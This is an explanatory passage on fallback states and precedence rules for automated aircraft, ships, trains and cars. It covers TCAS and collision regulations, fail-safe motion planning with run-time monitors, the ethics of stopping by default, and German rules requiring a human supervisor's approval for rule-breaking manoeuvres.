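In January 2001, before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee air traffic controller gave one of them an instruction that contradicted TCAS. According to Albright (2012) in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, pilots were already meant to follow TCAS in such a conflict under American rules, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, did not cover it.

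Three months after the Überlingen collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after it. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to *Überlingen*, an article on MiGFlug's company blog. FlightGlobal quotes BFU's view that the design of TCAS leaves crews only one possible procedure, which is to follow the advisory even if they have to depart from an air traffic controller's instructions or the right-of-way rules. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre.

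Ranking TCAS above air traffic controllers makes sense even if TCAS is not right more often than they are. It matters most that TCAS gives the two crews compatible instructions and that both crews follow them. A pilot who departs from an advisory, even after careful judgement, can fly into an aircraft whose crew is following theirs. BFU's recommendations still make an exception for cases where complying would endanger the aircraft, since descending just above a mountain, for example, could cause a crash.

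A clear rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. In June 2011, when the precedence rule was more than seven years old, a Germanwings Airbus came within 50 ft vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 km) horizontally of another aircraft near Bern. One of the crews had followed TCAS at first but then obeyed air traffic control, according to an Aviation Herald article on the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum.

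### Ships that must hold their course

The international collision regulations at sea, known as COLREG, assign duties to each vessel but tell sailors when to depart from them. When two power-driven ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its right must keep out of the way. Rule 17 requires the other ship to hold its course and speed, so that the first can predict where it will be.

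The ship that must hold its course may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking proper action. It must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Under Rule 17, a power-driven ship that acts early should, if circumstances allow, not turn left for a ship on its left, because the other ship may be belatedly turning right, towards the same water. This restriction serves the same purpose as the paired instructions from TCAS, but the ships don't have to exchange signals.

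Rule 17 works partly because ships usually have time to react. Two ships approaching at right angles, each at 15 knots, take about eight and a half minutes to close a gap of 3 nautical miles. The rule gives no distance at which "may" becomes "must", because that depends on how fast each ship can turn or slow down. The designer of an autonomous ship therefore has to set these thresholds. The ship will turn just as the other begins to give way if they are too early, and no manoeuvre can prevent a collision if they are too late.

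Rules also conflict at sea. Suppose a ship has one vessel crossing from its right and another from its left. It has to keep clear of the first and, under Rule 17, hold its course for the second, and it cannot do both. Rule 2 covers such cases by requiring sailors to take account of special circumstances, including the limits of the vessels involved, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. It also does not excuse anyone who neglects the precautions of good seamanship. A captain who holds course into an avoidable collision therefore can't cite Rule 17 alone as a defense.

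Rule 2 is more useful to a controller than a fixed ranking of duties because it never requires the impossible. It is also harder to apply, because it doesn't specify which duty to set aside or how close a danger must be to count as "immediate". It ranks avoiding immediate danger first and leaves much of the rest to judgement.

### What an autonomous ship must fall back to

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code, included in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires these ships to follow COLREG and gives them no privilege over conventional ships. A human master, on board or ashore, remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene.

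The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. gCaptain reports that IMO plans to agree in December on the framework for a period of gathering experience, and to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030. Under IMO's road map, that version would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

Under the code, a ship enters a predefined fallback state when it cannot stay within its operational envelope (the capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole). A ship that loses one system but can still operate within the envelope is only in a "degraded state" and may carry on. Each fallback state needs a plan for entering it, staying in it safely and recovering from it. The ship's official record must list the conditions for entering each fallback state and, if there are several, any order in which the ship tries them. If the fallback state fails, a contingency plan applies.

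Unlike the usual definition of a minimal-risk condition for cars, this one does not require the ship to be stopped, because a ship that loses its engine can keep drifting. If that happens 6 nautical miles from a rocky coast and the wind pushes the ship towards the rocks at 1.5 knots, it will run aground in four hours. In the open ocean, the same drift might be harmless for days. An anchor can hold the ship in place, but only if the water is shallow enough and the seabed suitable, and a ship anchored in a busy shipping lane is a hazard much like a car stopped in a traffic lane. The code requires that someone ashore or the ship itself be able to drop the anchor during a fallback.

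A lost connection can also trigger a fallback state, which the ship's machinery has to maintain without a link to shore. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, because a ship that can only stop its engine and drift has no safe fallback near the coast.

The code also specifies that being in a fallback state should not create an "intolerable risk", a limit that the definitions for cars lack. But it defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. Each country's maritime authority is left to set the threshold, so two authorities could approve different fallbacks for the same ship.

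### Trains, and the exception in tunnels

Stopping is a much better fallback on a railway. Signalling divides the line into sections and normally admits only one train to each, so a stopped train has a red signal behind it. A train's brakes also apply automatically if they lose air pressure or their control circuit breaks. A driver who is unsure what is wrong can therefore usually stop before investigating.

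A burning train in a tunnel is the main exception. Smoke collects in the tunnel, passengers have to climb down in the dark, and firefighters may be far away. A train 5 km from the exit can get out in less than four minutes at 80 km/h, while passengers walking at 1 m/s would need 83 minutes. Under European tunnel rules, the train should leave the tunnel whenever possible. Meanwhile, staff shut down the ventilation so that it does not spread smoke, and on trains designed for longer tunnels, passengers move away from the fire. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, also list a prolonged stop as a separate risk, because passengers may panic and climb out onto the track even if nothing is burning.

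This is why a passenger who pulls the emergency handle does not always stop the train. BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail* describes a handle that alerts the driver, who can override the request and keep the train moving until it reaches a safe place to stop, such as a station or the track beyond a tunnel. The alarm stops the train automatically if the train is at a platform or the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. At a platform, someone may be caught in a door, and everyone can get off easily. If the driver does not respond, there may be nobody able to choose a better place to stop.

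The driver doesn't need to know exactly what has happened to use the override. A passenger may have pulled the handle because of a fire, an illness or a prank, and a station is a better place to deal with any of them than a tunnel. However, the override applies to the passenger's request, not to every reason for braking. If the train may also be about to derail, driving on could be more dangerous than stopping beside the smoke.

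### What carries over to roads

Designers of road vehicles can borrow aviation's practice of deciding in advance which instruction takes precedence. The ambiguity between TCAS and air traffic control resembles the one a car faces when a police officer waves it through a red light. But a fixed order can still be wrong, as it was when Waymo's software ranked moving out of the way above staying stopped for school buses. Aviation settled one recurring conflict between two identifiable sources, where the choice was simply up or down. Roads produce many more combinations, so a designer can't write a separate precedence rule for each.

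Planned refuges would also work well for cars. A robotaxi could store a list of stopping places along its route, as an uncrewed aircraft stores landing sites, and update it as it passes them. If the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost their connection, as reported in one account, such a lost-link procedure could have taken at least some of them off the elevated roads. Cars that can still drive safely could also follow a rule based on the passenger alarm: keep moving towards a refuge while a person decides, and stop if no answer comes within a set time. A car that can no longer detect the road shouldn't do this, because it has no driver on board to steer it to the refuge.

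Road vehicles are not kept apart the way trains and aircraft are. A stopped train has an empty section behind it, and air traffic controllers can send other aircraft away from a runway that an Autoland aeroplane is blocking. On a motorway, the next car may be two seconds behind. Some motorways have signs that can close a lane, but an operator has to notice the stopped car first, and drivers have to obey the signs.

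A car also cannot rely on everyone around it to know the procedure. Flight crews are trained to respond to TCAS, and even they sometimes respond incorrectly, as the incident near Bern showed. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and pedestrians don't carry one. Two automated cars could agree by radio which of them goes left, but the agreement would not include a cyclist between them.

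## How can a controller keep a safe fallback within reach?

A controller can keep a fallback within reach by rejecting every plan without one. Before each new movement, it checks that the car could still reach a safe state afterwards. If the check fails, the car carries out the last fallback that passed. Under certain assumptions, this guarantees that the car always has a fallback. But a stop in a live motorway lane can also pass the check, and the guarantee doesn't cover the danger from traffic behind.

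### A plan with a way out

An uncrewed aircraft can store its lost-link plan before take-off, but traffic changes so quickly that a car has to renew its fallback as it drives. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how to do this in every planning cycle:

1. The main planner, which can be a learned one, proposes an intended path based on what other road users will most likely do.
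2. A prediction program works out every place that each road user could legally reach, however unlikely.
3. The checker finds the last point on the intended path from which the car could still avoid all those places.
4. From that point, a simpler planner computes a fail-safe path that brakes or swerves and ends in a safe state.
5. If it finds one, the car may follow the intended path up to that point, with the fail-safe path attached. If not, the car keeps to the path from the previous cycle, including its fail-safe ending.

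A proof by induction shows that the car always has a fallback. The car starts at a standstill, where its fallback is to stay put. Suppose that in some later cycle it has a checked path to a safe state. In the next cycle, either the new plan passes the check and brings its own fallback, or it fails and the car keeps the old one. The old fallback is still valid because the earlier check covered everything that other road users could legally have done since.

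A fail-safe path lasts only a few seconds, so it has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff accept a state if the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to brake, or to swerve into the next lane. For a stationary obstacle, the two distances are

$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} + v\,\delta, \qquad d_{\text{swerve}} = v\left(\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a}} + \delta\right)$$

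Here $v$ is the car's speed, $b$ its braking, $a$ its sideways acceleration, $w$ the distance it has to move sideways and $\delta$ its reaction time. With the limits listed for the tests ($b$ = 4 m/s², $a$ = 8 m/s², $w$ = 3.5 m and $\delta$ = 0.3 s), a car at 50 km/h needs 28 m to brake but only 17 m to swerve. It can therefore start swerving later than it could start braking, if the next lane is free.

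Other designs also pair a planned path with a fail-safe one. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each part of the software that can propose a manoeuvre must supply both, and the fail-safe path must avoid a collision even under worst-case assumptions.

### States with no way out

The checker must keep the car out of inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* defines these as states from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a large wall. The vehicle can no longer avoid hitting the wall. Finding every such state in traffic takes a great deal of computation. Finding one way for the car to avoid a collision is much easier, and it is enough to show that the car is not in such a state.

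Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, sets three conditions for avoiding these states. A robot has to take account of its own dynamics, of how other objects will move, and of an unlimited time ahead. The second condition matters because stopping is not enough when something is coming towards the robot. If the robot moves at speed $v$, can accelerate or brake at $a$, and meets an object approaching at speed $u$ on the same line, it has to brake, reverse and match the object's speed. It needs a distance of

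$$d = \frac{(v+u)^2}{2a}$$

A robot that is moving at 10 m/s and decelerates at $a$ = 5 m/s² needs 10 m to avoid a stationary object, but 40 m to avoid one approaching at 10 m/s.

Fraichard examined three popular collision-avoidance methods, which museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair had used among crowds. Each method broke at least one condition, yet the robots had no noticeable collision problems. He suggests this was only because people kept out of the robots' way.

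Meeting all three conditions strictly can make a robot freeze. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues point out that crowds create so many inevitable collision states that a robot would have to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot proceed if it is low enough. This lets the robot move more freely, but its safety is no longer guaranteed.

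### From the test track to recorded traffic

Pek and Althoff tried their method in 127 drives with a BMW, at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). In one test, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and made it weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of a car, and the fail-safe path stopped it just in front of the dummy. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in every drive.

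Pek and Althoff also applied the checks to recordings of a person driving a 17 km route near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.4%) found a fail-safe path. In the other 101, an automated car would have had to start its previous fallback. They judged 47 of those interventions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car ahead or the sensor data were too uncertain.

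The other 54 were unnecessary. In 33 of them, the prediction program lacked the right-of-way rules, so it allowed for other drivers turning across the car's path. The solver failed in 14, and the map caused the remaining 7, all in one situation. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The checks ran about four times a second, so a single event could account for several of the 54.

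This is good evidence that the method need not make a car drive too cautiously in town, but weaker evidence about safety, because the dangerous situations used foam dummies and simulated traffic, and the recorded drives had a human at the wheel. The route had speed limits of 30 to 100 km/h, and none of the test drives involved motorway speeds.

### When standing in the lane counts as safe

The proof assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, that the car brakes and steers as its model predicts, and that other road users obey the law. The prediction program can adjust when someone visibly breaks a rule, but it can't anticipate that a driver is about to look at a phone. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting property "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others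 follow the traffic rules.

When the car brakes in its own lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the vehicles behind, because it assumes they will keep the safe distance the law requires. It takes them into account only if the car changes lane. Pek and Althoff give standing still in a "dedicated area" as an example of a safe state, but their method also accepts stops elsewhere. In the test with a foam pedestrian, the car swerved into the next lane and stopped there.

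Without the assumption, such a stop may be an inevitable collision state. Suppose a car is standing in a motorway lane and a driver approaches at 110 km/h without noticing it. If the car can only escape forwards, it needs the same 233 m gap as the car that pulled out from a standstill in the earlier example. Once the driver is closer than that, only the driver can prevent the crash. The proof still holds because the driver is breaking the law, which helps the company in court but does little to protect the passengers.

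Safety guarantees for slower robots are similarly limited. A robot that can't see everything around it can't rule out every collision, so *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* guarantees only "passive" safety, meaning that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. According to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), being stopped keeps the impact small. That makes sense for a robot in a corridor, but not for a car that stops on a motorway and is hit from behind.

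### A fallback that ends on the shoulder

A stricter design would count only a shoulder or an exit as a safe end state on a motorway. Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the lane beside the hard shoulder. Moving over takes 4 seconds and 120 m, and braking gently at 3 m/s² takes another 10 seconds and 150 m. To check this fallback before starting it, the car has to see 270 m of shoulder. If its sensors reach only 200 m, its speed has to satisfy

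$$4v + \frac{v^2}{6} \le 200$$

which limits it to about 25 m/s (89 km/h). The choice of end state therefore restricts the car's normal speed long before anything breaks.

The car also has to see behind it if it needs to cross another lane first. A driver in that lane may be approaching at 130 km/h, and may take 1.5 seconds to react and then brake comfortably at 3 m/s². If the car changes lane at 90 km/h, the driver needs a gap of about 37 m. If it has already slowed to 36 km/h, the driver needs 153 m. The car should therefore keep its speed up until it has left the traffic lanes, whereas an emergency stop would slow it immediately.

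From the left lane of three, the car needs three lane changes to reach the shoulder. If each takes 4 seconds plus up to 10 seconds of waiting for a gap, the manoeuvre can take 42 seconds, and the steering has to work throughout. A car that steers by electric motor would need a second motor or some other way to steer if the first failed. If the sensors, computer and steering together draw 2 kW, they use about 23 watt-hours in that time, or 139 if the car instead drives 5 km to an exit at 72 km/h. A small backup battery can supply either amount, but it needs its own wiring so that a single fault does not disable both it and the main supply.

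Sensors are the hardest part. The tests in Munich assumed that other vehicles could accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². After 2 seconds, such a vehicle may be 10 m ahead of or behind its expected position, and after 5 seconds about 62 m. No planner can check a 42-second path in advance against everything other vehicles might do, so the car has to keep checking on the way to the shoulder. Without sensor data, it can follow a stored path for a few seconds, which may be long enough to lose most of its speed in its lane, but it cannot cross a motorway this way.

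A designer could keep stopping in the lane as the last option in the hierarchy of stopping places and require that no single fault leave the car with only that option. The car could then still reach the shoulder after losing one sensor or its main power supply, but it might not be able to after two faults at once.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Fail-safe planning is a form of run-time assurance, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes as a check on a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. In one version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the complex controller and hands control to a simple, well-tested backup when necessary. The safety filters described earlier are another version. They adjust the controller's commands instead of replacing the controller.

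The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 ft above the ground. The backup only had to prevent the crash, whatever the reason the pilot had stopped flying.

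The timing of the switch depends on the backup. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, its backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The backup needs 40 m to stop, and the car travels 2 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch by 42 m. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h even though the monitor worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can add a margin, but the backup will then take over more often.

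*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) found the same trade-off. Having the monitor look further ahead can make collisions less likely, but the safety controller then took over much more often.

This design appeals to companies because they can update the complex controller without repeating every safety proof. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposes having a supervisor built to the strictest level of the car industry's functional-safety standard check a planner that does not meet that level. The researchers illustrated the concept with a driverless race car.

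Simplex normally requires engineers to prove beforehand that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. In the paper's case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. As in fail-safe planning, the checks apply to each command sequence, so engineers don't have to trust whatever produced it.

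### Failing to a stop or carrying on with less

A fallback can let the vehicle keep driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses definitions by Stolte and colleagues. Under these, a fail-safe system gives up its task after a fault and moves to a defined, safe condition. A fail-degraded system continues its task less well, but still safely. The definitions also distinguish a safe state from a minimal-risk condition, which may be the best the vehicle can reach and still be too dangerous.

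For example, a sensor fault may cut a car's view ahead to 50 m. If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in that distance from 20 m/s (72 km/h), so it could drive to the next exit at that speed instead of stopping in the lane. Colwell and colleagues, whose work Brettin and colleagues summarise, call this reduced set of conditions a restricted operational domain. The car stays within its original operational design domain (ODD) but uses only the part that its remaining equipment can handle.

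A car driving with a fault needs a time limit, because a second fault could remove the fallback altogether. If the chance of a second fault is 1 in 10,000 per hour, driving three minutes to an exit carries a risk of 5 in a million. Finishing a two-hour trip carries 40 times that risk. The limit also depends on what has failed. A car that can't see as far as usual can keep driving slowly, but one whose remaining brake circuit is losing pressure should stop as soon as it can.

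### Ending the wait

None of these methods guarantees that the car makes progress. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the induction proof, because it can always remain at a standstill. The car behind the broken-down lorry could keep waiting if its planner rejects every way past. Designers therefore need separate measures against deadlock.

A controller can slow the car early to gain time to identify what is ahead. Suppose a car at 20 m/s detects an unclear shape 100 m away and can brake comfortably at 3 m/s². It needs 67 m to stop, so it has 1.7 seconds to decide before it must brake to a halt. If it starts slowing to 10 m/s immediately, it has 6.7 seconds. If the shape turns out to be a cardboard box at the roadside, the car never has to stop. Slowing early helps only when the car is uncertain about what is ahead, not when its rules conflict. On a motorway, the benefit of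 the extra time also has to outweigh the risk of being hit from behind.

A controller can also commit to a choice for a minimum time. With a minimum of 2 seconds, the car passing the lorry could switch only three times in its 8 seconds over the line, instead of up to 80. Safety must still override the commitment, so the car should abandon the manoeuvre if it no longer has a checked fallback, but not because another option now scores slightly better.

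A controller also needs to avoid leaving a fallback too readily. In Pek and Althoff's method, the car returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes the check, so it could alternate between normal driving and the fallback. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (2019) shows that this can be dangerous. In one simulation, a collision-avoidance system kept triggering fallbacks while the vehicle's guidance ignored other road users, and the vehicle eventually hit a cyclist. The paper proposes tightening the limits on the vehicle's movement after each fallback, bringing them closer to the limits of the area in which it can already stop.

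A time limit can end waits that the planner cannot end itself. The car needs a clock that keeps running from one planning cycle to the next. The limit should depend on the place, perhaps two minutes on a quiet street and a few seconds in a motorway lane. When it expires, the car asks for help. Remote staff may be overloaded, as they were in San Francisco, which would leave the car deadlocked. It therefore also needs a second limit, after which it acts alone, for example by moving to the nearest stopping place it can reach safely.

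Some deadlocks are easier to prevent by leaving roads out of the ODD. Suppose a bridge has no shoulder for 2 km, and a car with a fault can cross it at 72 km/h. The crossing takes 100 seconds, so a car whose reserve power lasts 60 seconds should not use the bridge. Roadworks can close a shoulder, and a storm can fill the refuges, so the route planner has to update the list of excluded roads during the day. Excluding roads makes trips longer, and in some cities excluding a single bridge could cut the service area in two.

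### Where a remote driver may take over

Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to remote operation. Companies often present remote operation as a way to extend an automated driving system (ADS) beyond its limits. For example, a car reaches roadworks that its ADS can't handle, and a remote driver steers it through. If the connection then fails, neither can bring the car to safety, because the remote driver has lost control and the ADS is in conditions it wasn't designed for.

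More reliable networks can't remove this risk, because the car's manufacturer does not control the mobile masts or how many people use them. Stopping in a straight line is not a good answer either, since Brettin and other researchers found in earlier simulations that it can be unsafe on an urban road with a human driver following.

One proposal would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre without any connection. A dedicated onboard system, separate from the ADS if necessary, would perform only this manoeuvre. In the proposal's example, the ADS can drive on a highway in dry weather, a remote driver can also manage in rain, and the onboard fallback works in both. None of the three can handle snow, so an authority could permit the service in summer but not in winter. A weak connection would still interrupt trips, but safety would no longer depend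 on the connection.

The proposal applies to remote assistance as well as remote driving. Brettin and colleagues find exceptions conceivable in emergencies, such as a rescue after a natural disaster, but want them studied further. They also acknowledge that a system that can reach a minimal-risk condition without human help is itself a Level 4 system. A company that hired remote drivers to avoid building a Level 4 system would therefore still have to solve part of that problem.

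That part may be easier than full automation, since a car can stop safely in roadworks without understanding every temporary sign, as long as it recognises workers and free space. The idea is still a concept in a preprint that reports no tests of such a system. One of the four researchers works for Vay, a remote-driving company. The researchers do not specify what counts as an adequate minimal-risk condition. If stopping in the lane is enough, remote drivers could take cars through most motorway roadworks, but if the car has to reach a shoulder, they could not take it through any stretch where the shoulder is closed and the car cannot get to the far end alone.

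## Should stopping be the default, and who may permit a rule to be broken?

The case for stopping by default is strong when a car on a slow street cannot reliably identify what is ahead. It is weaker in fast traffic, and weaker still when the facts are clear but the car's rules conflict. German legislators have partly decided which rules a car may break to keep going, while Britain, California and Texas leave most of that decision to manufacturers.

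### The argument for stopping by default

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that is unsure should choose the action least likely to do grave harm.
2. A stationary vehicle is less likely to do grave harm than a moving one.
3. An unsure system should therefore stop.

The argument applies only when a system is uncertain. The car behind the broken-down lorry has located the lorry, the driver and the centre line, so waiting would need a different justification, such as a duty never to break a traffic rule when the car can stand still.

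The claim that a stationary vehicle does the least harm is based only on the vehicle's own energy, not that of the traffic around it. In the earlier motorway example, a crash from behind had about five times as much energy if the car in front was standing still as it did if that car kept moving at 60 km/h. Stopping endangers moving traffic, but it protects a stationary car or a person ahead, because a car that stops in time does not hit them. The claim therefore holds only where most of the people at risk are stationary.

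A vehicle can cause harm without colliding with anything. In San Francisco, a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

A defender could change the premise to say that a vehicle standing clear of traffic is the safest. That is much more plausible, but the conclusion then becomes that the car should drive clear of traffic before stopping, which it may not be able to do safely when its software is uncertain.

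### Why a stop may still be the better bet

Defenders of stopping can point out that a car can usually move off again after a stop but can't undo hitting someone. This justifies a short stop much better than a long one. Suppose moving off now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a person, and ten more seconds of sensor data would reduce it to 1 in 100,000. Even at the rate assumed earlier for a motorway lane, 1 in a million per second, standing for those ten seconds adds only another 1 in 100,000, so the wait is clearly worth it. But after 20 minutes the risk from standing reaches 120 in 100,000, more than the 100 in 100,000 from moving off at once.

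Stops are also easy to audit. An inspector can check from a log whether a car stopped when its confidence fell below a set level. To check whether a car correctly minimised harm, the inspector also has to examine the probabilities of harm it used, which its manufacturer has an interest in keeping low. But the inspector can't tell from the log whether a stop was wise, so a company whose cars regularly block junctions could still pass the audit.

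Another reason to stop is that it is predictable, since other drivers can easily plan around a car that stays put. But they first have to notice that the car is stationary, which is hard on a motorway.

The most serious reply is that harm estimates are least reliable when uncertainty is high. The estimate for moving is usually less reliable than the one for stopping, because it depends on unreliable sensor readings. The risk of stopping on a given road depends mostly on traffic, which engineers can study beforehand. Suppose that, per 100,000 cases, stopping leads to 20 crashes and the best estimate for moving is 10. If the true figure for moving is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, its average is 37. A controller that uses the best estimate of 10 will move, but one that uses the average of 37 will stop.

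### The argument for always minimising expected harm

That example also supports the opposing view, that stopping deserves no special status. Every action, including a stop, carries some expected harm, and a system with no reason to prefer more harm to less should take the action with the lowest total. An outcome-based controller can account for poor sensors, whether an action can be reversed, and the risk of being hit from behind, and it will then stop wherever stopping is best.

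The argument is weak where it moves from "every action carries some expected harm" to "the system should take the action with the least", because the system may not know how much harm to expect from each action. In the example, it had to assume that 1, 10 and 100 were equally likely. A car that has never encountered an object like the one ahead has little basis for assuming any particular probabilities, and different ones could reverse its choice.

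Sometimes rough limits are enough. If $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest plausible risks of an action, the car can safely prefer moving when

$$u_{\text{move}} < l_{\text{stop}}$$

Suppose stopping in a motorway lane carries a risk of between 8 and 20 in 10,000, and driving to a refuge carries a risk of between 2 and 7 in 10,000. The car should drive on, even though neither risk is known precisely. If failing sensors widen the range for driving to between 2 and 40, the ranges overlap and no longer show which option is safer.

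Cars need a default for cases where the ranges overlap. A car can usually detect that it is on a motorway even when it cannot identify what is ahead, so its designers can set a different default for each type of road, using fleet data. These data are better evidence than one car's estimate of a single scene, but they are currently limited because crash records rarely show how long vehicles stood in the road.

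*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) separates the moral choice from the calculation. Its method describes the risk of possible accidents with parameters set in advance, treats road users as having claims on the vehicle, and can apply any of several decision rules. The aim is to accommodate different moral positions and evaluate how acceptable the resulting decisions are to society. This makes moral disagreement easier to study, but a company that puts such a car on the road still has to choose one decision rule.

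### Is it worse to act than to allow harm?

Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagines a rescuer driving to save five people from the tide. She argues that the rescuer may leave one person elsewhere in danger, but may not drive over someone trapped on the road to reach the five. If stopping only allows harm, this distinction supports having a car stop even when moving would lead to fewer injuries.

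However, stopping often causes harm rather than just allowing it. A car that stops in a motorway lane puts an obstacle in front of other drivers, and a car that blocks an ambulance prevents other people from helping. The distinction between causing and allowing harm fits better when a car is already standing in a safe place and would have to put a bystander at risk to help someone else.

For the designer, the distinction is weaker still. A driver who freezes in an emergency may have chosen nothing, but a designer who programs cars to stop has chosen the stops and can foresee some of the crashes. Suppose a fleet's policy leads to these numbers of serious injuries a year:

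| Policy when unsure | Quiet streets | Fast roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Always keep going | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Stop on quiet streets, keep going on fast roads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who still thinks injuries caused by a moving car are worse can give them more weight. On fast roads, that changes the choice only if one such injury counts for more than three injuries caused by stopping.

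Germany's Ethics Commission, a 14-member panel appointed by the transport minister, wrote in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It reasoned that such a policy is in everyone's interest when it is set before anyone knows who the victims will be. The commission compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

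The condition of equal reduction is hard to meet. The mixed policy in the table results in half as many injuries as always stopping, but it may move some risk from drivers behind the car to road workers ahead of it. The commission also held that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, which is another reason not to shift risk onto the road workers. A designer who followed the commission would therefore need to know how many people are injured under each policy and who they are.

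The commission refused to extend the argument to sacrificing one person in an actual emergency to save several. Its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

### How traffic law excuses a breach

Some apparent rule conflicts disappear when engineers include the exceptions already in the law. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white centre line if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. Texas law lets a driver move left of the centre to pass an obstruction, after giving way to oncoming vehicles that are an immediate hazard. On a clear British road, the car behind the lorry can therefore pass wide lawfully, and it faces a conflict only if its designers programmed the ban without the exception.

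Traffic codes also rank some instructions. In Germany, a police officer's signals take precedence over all other traffic rules, although the driver must still take care. An officer waving cars through a red light therefore overrides the light. Aviation resolved the conflict between TCAS and air traffic control in the same way, by ranking one above the other.

Many legal systems have a general defence of necessity for emergencies that no specific exception covers. Under Germany's law on regulatory offences, a breach is not unlawful if it averts a present danger that nothing else could avert and protects an interest that substantially outweighs the one it harms. English courts accept a similar defence, called duress of circumstances, when a driver reasonably fears death or serious injury. In either country, a driver who swerves over the line to avoid a child might have a defence, but a ten-minute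 wait behind a lorry would not normally justify crossing it.

These defences suit people better than software. A court judges a driver's decision afterwards, when the circumstances are known, but a designer has to specify the decision before they arise. The Ethics Commission similarly thought that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but may not be to blame, and that such judgements could not readily be turned into general instructions for a machine. The necessity defence may also be harder to apply to a planned breach, because a company that foresaw the danger could perhaps have averted it by keeping its cars off that road.

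D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that most ordinary driving satisfies safety, mobility and the traffic code together, and that the three are in tension only in exceptional scenarios. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, examine what it would take to let automated vehicles break rules to reduce risk, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. They find current traffic rules unsuitable for automated vehicles, but also oppose a separate set of rules for them. They propose instead that public bodies, with input from citizens, define a goal function, a formula for what the cars should achieve.

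### Germany: stop, then ask a person

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a vehicle to enter a minimal-risk state if it can continue only by violating road traffic law, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021). The international definitions of a minimal-risk condition (MRC) don't list rule conflict as a reason to stop.

Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill for the act, the stopped vehicle then sends proposed manoeuvres and data about the scene to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve a manoeuvre. If the supervisor specifies one that would endanger anyone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stay in, or return to, a minimal-risk state.

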